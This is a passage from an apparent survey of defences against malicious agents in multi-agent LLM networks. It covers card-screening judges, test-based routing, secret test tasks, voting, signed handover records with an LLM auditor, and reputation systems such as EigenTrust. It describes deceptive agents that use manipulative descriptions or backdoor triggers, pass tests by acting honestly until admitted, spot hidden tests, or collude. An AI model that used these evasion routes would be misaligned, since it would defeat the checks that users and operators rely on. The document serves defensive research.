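SECCARD, the filter that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built, examines a card before it reaches the orchestrator's model. It checks that the required fields are present and applies fixed rules to detect signs such as disguised characters or skills that don't fit the description. A separate language model then classifies the text as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it cannot make it take any action.

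To test the judge, the researchers took 60 benign cards from their web survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for each kind of manipulation in their classification. The best of nine judges, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0 percent of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of the originals. The nine judges also examined 260 invented cards and caught between 25.8 and 92.3 percent of them. The table shows five of the nine judges.

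| Judge | Altered cards caught | Their originals flagged | Invented cards caught | Real untrustworthy cards caught | Real benign cards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
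| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

The last two columns come from the 310 cards that the team found on the web, 28 of which its labelers considered suspicious or malicious. These columns are probably a better guide to ordinary use. The 1.7 percent figure is a single false alarm among 60 cards, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 percent. GPT-5.5 flagged 14 of the 282 benign web cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 suspicious or malicious ones, but an operator who relied on it would turn away almost half of honest providers.

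Mistral Nemo's scores differ widely partly because of how the researchers counted catches. They counted a real card as caught if the judge gave it any flag, but an altered or invented malicious card only if the judge called it malicious.

The main weakness of such a filter is that it cannot check a claim of skill, because its only input is text. GPT-5.5 caught 98 percent of the altered cards with deceptive skills, but it must have relied on traces of the deception in the wording. The researchers did not test whether the cards would have fooled an orchestrator, and they leave attackers who adapt to the filter for future work.

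A filter is still useful if it forces a dishonest operator to replace manipulative text with a plain lie about an agent's skill, because testing can expose that lie. Warning the orchestrator's model is a weaker substitute, since prompting helped only partly in SUA-Arena.

### What a 1.7 percent false-positive rate costs

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 cards and one in 1,000 is malicious. If the filter matched GPT-5.5's results on the altered cards, it would sort the registry's cards as follows.

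| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cards | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Benign cards | 1,698 | 98,202 | 99,900 |

Only 97 of the 1,795 alarms, or about 5 percent, are correct. At ten minutes per flagged card, a person would need about 300 hours to review them all, or three hours for every malicious card found. The rates from the real cards produce nearly 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of alarms are correct, and finding each malicious card takes more than nine hours of review.

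Despite its false alarms, the filter reduces the share of malicious cards from one in 1,000 to about one in 33,000 among those that pass. Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged agents. An orchestrator that skips a flagged agent for a single task loses little if another provider is about as good, but a registry that removes every flagged agent shuts out 1,698 honest operators and may leave users of a rare specialty with no provider.

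A registry could also give a more resource-intensive test only to the agents that the filter flags. If 90 percent of malicious agents and 5 percent of honest ones fail this test, independently of the filter's result, then 87 malicious and 85 honest agents fail both. About half of the rejections would be correct, compared with one in 19 with the filter alone.

The calculation treats each card as a separate operator's only attempt. But an operator who publishes 50 malicious cards, each with a 3 percent chance of passing, has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one through. A registry that lets operators create identities for almost nothing therefore weakens its filter.

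### Routing on test results

A router can also ignore descriptions altogether and choose agents by their results on test questions. *Linguistic Firewall* presents one such router, called ANTAP. Before an agent joins, the network's operator runs it on 1,000 questions with known answers. The agent scores +1 on a question if it answers correctly and makes no unauthorized tool call, and −1 otherwise.

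An embedding model converts each question into a list of 768 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. A regression then finds the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that best predict agent *i*'s scores from these numbers. When a new request arrives, the router converts it into a list *z* in the same way, multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds up the results:

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>* · *z*

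The agent with the highest *s<sub>i</sub>* gets the task. Text in an Agent Card cannot affect the choice because the card is not an input. Adding an agent requires only running the test questions again and doing one multiplication, and the other agents' weights stay the same.

The main experiments used four honest agents and one malicious agent with a manipulative description. On multiple-choice exam questions, the malicious agent captured 75.3 percent of requests under AutoGen's standard selector, which reads descriptions, and 0.2 percent under ANTAP. With ANTAP, the share of correct answers was 65.1 percent, up from 12.3 percent with AutoGen. In a separate comparison, ANTAP chose an agent in 27 milliseconds, compared with 428 for AutoGen.

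This was an easy test for ANTAP because the researchers had set the malicious agent to fail every question, so its test results were enough to rule it out. A harder test used models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared in the request. ANTAP chose these models for at most 2.4 percent of requests with triggers, compared with 73 to 79 percent for AutoGen. But half of the questions used to set ANTAP's weights also contained the triggers, and the operator of a real network would not know what the triggers were.

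ANTAP also depends on a trustworthy set of questions that resemble the real work. In the experiments, the questions used to set the weights and those used to measure the result came from the same exam collection. A network that offers contract review would have to write and grade contract questions, and do the same for every other service. An attacker, such as an agent earlier in a chain, can also still alter the request itself. In a test with harmful requests, which a suitable agent should refuse, ANTAP sent 55 percent to agents that complied. Adding words to the requests raised this share to at most about 63 percent. The same attack raised it from 64 percent to more than 86 percent for a rival router that also uses embeddings.

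### Test tasks and independent attestation

An orchestrator can test agents without a new kind of router by giving each candidate a few tasks with known answers and assigning it work only if it does well. In Mittal's simulation, a weak agent has a reliability of 0.55 and a good one 0.92. At those values, if the orchestrator sets 20 tasks and requires 16 correct answers, the good agent passes 98 percent of the time and the weak one 2 percent. With only ten tasks and a pass mark of eight, the weak agent passes 10 percent of the time.

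An entrance test works well for screening out incompetent agents, but a malicious agent can pass by working honestly until it is admitted. The orchestrator can respond by hiding tests among ordinary tasks. If 5 percent of an agent's tasks are secret tests and the orchestrator drops the agent after the first one it spoils, a malicious agent spoils an average of 19 real tasks before failing a test. The average is the same whether the agent spoils every task or one in a hundred, though the damage takes longer in the second case.

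In practice the number would be higher, because honest agents fail some tests too and the orchestrator has to tolerate a few failures before it drops an agent. The method also stops working if the agent can tell tests from real work, perhaps because the tests are shorter or repeated. Tests would be harder to recognize if they reused old tasks whose answers people have since confirmed.

When orchestrators each test every candidate agent themselves, they repeat one another's work. With independent attestation, a third party runs the tests once and signs a statement of the result, which any orchestrator can check. A useful statement would include the kind of task, the number of tests, the model version and an expiry date. It would supply evidence that an Agent Card has no field for.

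Attestation shifts trust to the tester. If providers pay for their own tests, a lenient tester will attract more customers. An operator can also submit a strong model for testing and then serve users with a cheaper one. Publishing the statements on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would not solve either problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that a blockchain can preserve credentials and reputation records that different organizations recognize, but cannot determine whether a language model's reasoning is correct.

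Orchestrators can partly check testers by secretly testing agents themselves, because an agent's failure despite a good attestation discredits both the agent and the tester that issued the attestation. Any test, whoever runs it, deters dishonest operators only if it meets Mittal's condition that faking a pass costs more than it gains.

### Duplicate work and voting

Some malicious agents will get through any screening. An orchestrator can limit the harm they do by giving the same task to several agents and accepting the majority's answer. This is easiest for questions with one short answer, such as the size of the liability cap in a contract.

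Suppose that 5 percent of agents are malicious and always wrong, that honest agents are right 85 percent of the time, and that a majority vote among three agents is wrong whenever at least two of them are.

| Arrangement | Correct results |
|---|---|
| One agent | 81% |
| Three agents, honest errors independent | 90% |
| Three agents, honest ones answer identically on half of the tasks | 87% |
| Three agents, honest ones always answer identically | 84% |

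Correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting because agents that make the same mistake cannot outvote it. In the last row, voting no longer corrects honest agents' errors, but two honest agents that are right still outvote a lone malicious one. The benefit would shrink further if the attacker knew which inputs mislead a widely used model, because it could then expect other agents to support a wrong answer. Choosing agents that run on different models and belong to different operators reduces both risks.

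Voting with three agents triples the cost, but an orchestrator can reduce it by hiring two and calling a third only if they disagree. If errors are independent, the first two disagree on about 31 percent of tasks, so the average falls to 2.3 agents per task without changing the results.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. If three agents receive the contract instead of one, the chance that at least one is malicious rises from 5 to 14 percent. Duplicate work therefore suits tasks where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the data is not sensitive. For other tasks, an orchestrator could duplicate a small random sample and use disagreements to find agents to investigate.

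### A signed record of every handover

When a long chain of agents produces a wrong answer, the user also needs to know which one caused it. Laws and colleagues designed a signed record of each task for this purpose.

The user starts the record by signing the task, a deadline and a list of agents that may work on it. Each agent then adds an entry with the work it did, the work that remains, the time and the name of the next agent. The entry also contains a hash, which is a short code computed from the previous entry that changes if anyone alters that entry. The agent signs its entry and passes on the whole record. If agent B later replaces agent A's correct extract of a contract, the hash in B's entry no longer matches A's entry, and B cannot forge A's signature on the altered entry.

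Agents can check the entire record at every hop, which takes negligible time compared with the language model's work. In the experiments, these checks caught every instance of four of the thirteen attacks while the task was still running: rewriting the user's task, altering the record of completed work, padding the task with extra text, and appointing oneself coordinator. The next agent rejects the message, so the attack causes a visible failure instead of a confidently wrong result, and the orchestrator can try again with other agents.

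The remaining attacks follow all the record's rules. For example, an agent that returns a false summary signs it as it would a true one. To detect these attacks, Laws and colleagues use an auditor, a language model that reads a condensed version of the record and names the agent it considers malicious.

Over all thirteen attacks, the checks and the auditor together had an average recall of 98 percent and an average precision of 83 percent. Recall is the share of cases in which the suspects included the malicious agent. Precision is the share of suspects in each case who were malicious. A broken link between two agents doesn't show which of them is lying, so both were suspects, and precision was 50 percent for each of the four attacks that the agents caught during the task.

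The auditor was least accurate at identifying agents that gave false intermediate results (83 percent) and agents that handed work to the least capable peer (92 percent). Its accuracy depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. When the researchers instead gave it an adapted version of a prompt designed to find honest failures, it identified the agent behind the bad handovers only 30 percent of the time.

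These rates do not show how well the auditor would work as an alarm. It is told that exactly one agent is malicious and that it must name one even if none is obviously guilty. The researchers ran it only on records of attacks. On the record of an honest task, it would have to accuse an innocent agent. If the auditor examined every task and one in 1,000 involved an attack, about 999 of every 1,000 accusations would be false.

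Laws and colleagues reply that users need to call the auditor only when they suspect something. A failed secret test or a disagreement between duplicate agents would be a better trigger than a user's suspicion. Even then, the auditor might mistake an honest error for an attack.

The design also assumes that malicious agents do not collude, and the auditor's instructions are to look for a single culprit. When a task goes unanswered, the design blames both the last agent known to have handed over the work and the agent that should have received it. This rule relies on the strong assumption that honest agents always respond in time, so an ordinary crash would put two honest agents under suspicion.

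The record is most useful when someone counts how often each agent comes under suspicion. Laws and colleagues suggest that repeated suspicion will gradually single out the malicious agent. For example, if nine links broke in a team of four, the malicious agent would appear in all nine and each honest agent in about three.

### Reputation

A reputation system turns such counts into a score that orchestrators use when choosing agents. One example is EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks.

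Each agent *i* subtracts its bad experiences with agent *j* from its good ones and treats a negative total as zero. It then divides by the sum of its totals for all agents. The result, *c<sub>ij</sub>*, is the share of its trust that *i* gives to *j*. The overall trust in agent *j* depends on what other agents give it, weighted by how much trust they have themselves:

*t<sub>j</sub>* = (1 − *a*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c<sub>ij</sub>* *t<sub>i</sub>* + *a* *p<sub>j</sub>*

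The second term gives a fixed allowance, *a*, to agents that the network trusts from the start, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is agent *j*'s share of it. The system repeats the calculation until the values settle.

Suppose a network has a planner, an honest summarizer, a malicious summarizer and its accomplice. The planner gives 90 percent of its trust to the honest summarizer and 10 percent to the malicious one, which did two good jobs to get established. The honest summarizer trusts only the planner, and the other two praise only each other. The planner is the only agent the network trusts from the start.

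| Agent | Share of trust, *a* = 0 | Share of trust, *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0% | 47% |
| Honest summarizer | 0% | 34% |
| Malicious summarizer and accomplice together | 100% | 19% |

Without the allowance, the dishonest pair ends up with all the trust, because trust keeps flowing to them from the planner and never leaves. With the allowance, the pair's share depends on how much trust the planner gives them. Ten accomplices instead of one would still hold 19 percent between them.

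This protection depends on accurate ratings. A planner that notices one wrong summary in five will judge an agent with a reliability of 0.55 to be right 91 percent of the time and one with 0.92 to be right 98 percent. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, it would need about 140 rated tasks from each instead of about 20. Laws and colleagues point out that some reputation systems for agents make this worse by relying on agents' reports of their own behavior. Secret tests and confirmed results are a much sounder basis for ratings.

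### Fake identities, late betrayals and newcomers

An operator who poses as many separate agents carries out a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in a 2002 paper of that name. EigenTrust limits what false identities gain by praising one another, but each can still earn trust from other agents by doing a few honest jobs. An operator can also abandon an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, as the deceivers did in the simulated used-car market.

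The remedy is to make a new identity cost more than a malicious agent can earn before someone exposes it. If an agent earns $2 from each of the 19 tasks it spoils before a secret test catches it, a deposit of more than $38 makes the scheme unprofitable. An honest provider that completes 1,000 tasks would have to set aside less than 4 cents per task and could get the deposit back when it leaves. The deposit would have to be much larger if one spoiled task could earn thousands of dollars, and it would not deter an attacker who cares only about causing damage.

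A malicious agent can build a good record and then exploit it. If an agent gets 950 of its first 1,000 tasks right and then spoils half of the next 100, its lifetime average is still 91 percent, but its average over the last 100 tasks is 50 percent. Recent results should therefore count for more, although scores based only on recent tasks are noisier and let a dishonest agent recover its standing sooner.

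AgentNet has no such protection. Its agents learn about one another only during practice, because nobody supplies correct answers for the real tasks.

Every measure that makes it harder for malicious agents to return under new identities also makes it harder for honest newcomers to get work. In EigenTrust, a newcomer that nobody has rated has no trust, so a router that always picks the most trusted agent would never send it a task. Orchestrators can reserve a small share of tasks for agents without a record. If newcomers get 5 percent of the tasks and a tenth of those go to malicious agents, the reserve adds at most half a percentage point to *d*. Starting newcomers on test tasks or low-stakes work would reduce the harm further.

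### Reputation among language-model agents

Results from agents that run on language models are mixed. Buyers in the used-car simulation did not use accurate seller ratings consistently, whereas agents using AEP stopped contacting malicious agents by the end of its small test.

Abedini and colleagues studied a related defense for agents that discuss a question as a group, in which agents give less weight to a suspect neighbor as the discussion goes on. They report that it limits an attacker's influence while honest agents keep cooperating, and that with suitable settings it also works against attackers who adapt to it. They consider it less practical to add honest agents, which takes a lot of resources, or to make agents more attached to their first opinion, which prevents them from reaching agreement.

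Their model also shows where lower trust cannot help. If everyone in a group of *N* can message everyone else, the attacker's share of the final average opinion is

1/*N* + *w*(*N* − 1)*ψ* / (*N*[1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*)])

Here *w* is the weight honest agents give the attacker among their neighbors, and *ψ* is, as before, their overall weight on neighbors' views. With six agents and *ψ* = 0.5, cutting *w* from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the attacker's share from 31 to 21 percent. The share cannot fall below 17 percent, because the attacker's own opinion is one of the six in the average.

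Lowering *w* does nothing against an attacker at the hub of a network, because the other agents receive information only from the hub. Agents that depend on a single orchestrator have the same problem. A bad rating for the orchestrator protects them only if they can get tasks and information from somewhere else.
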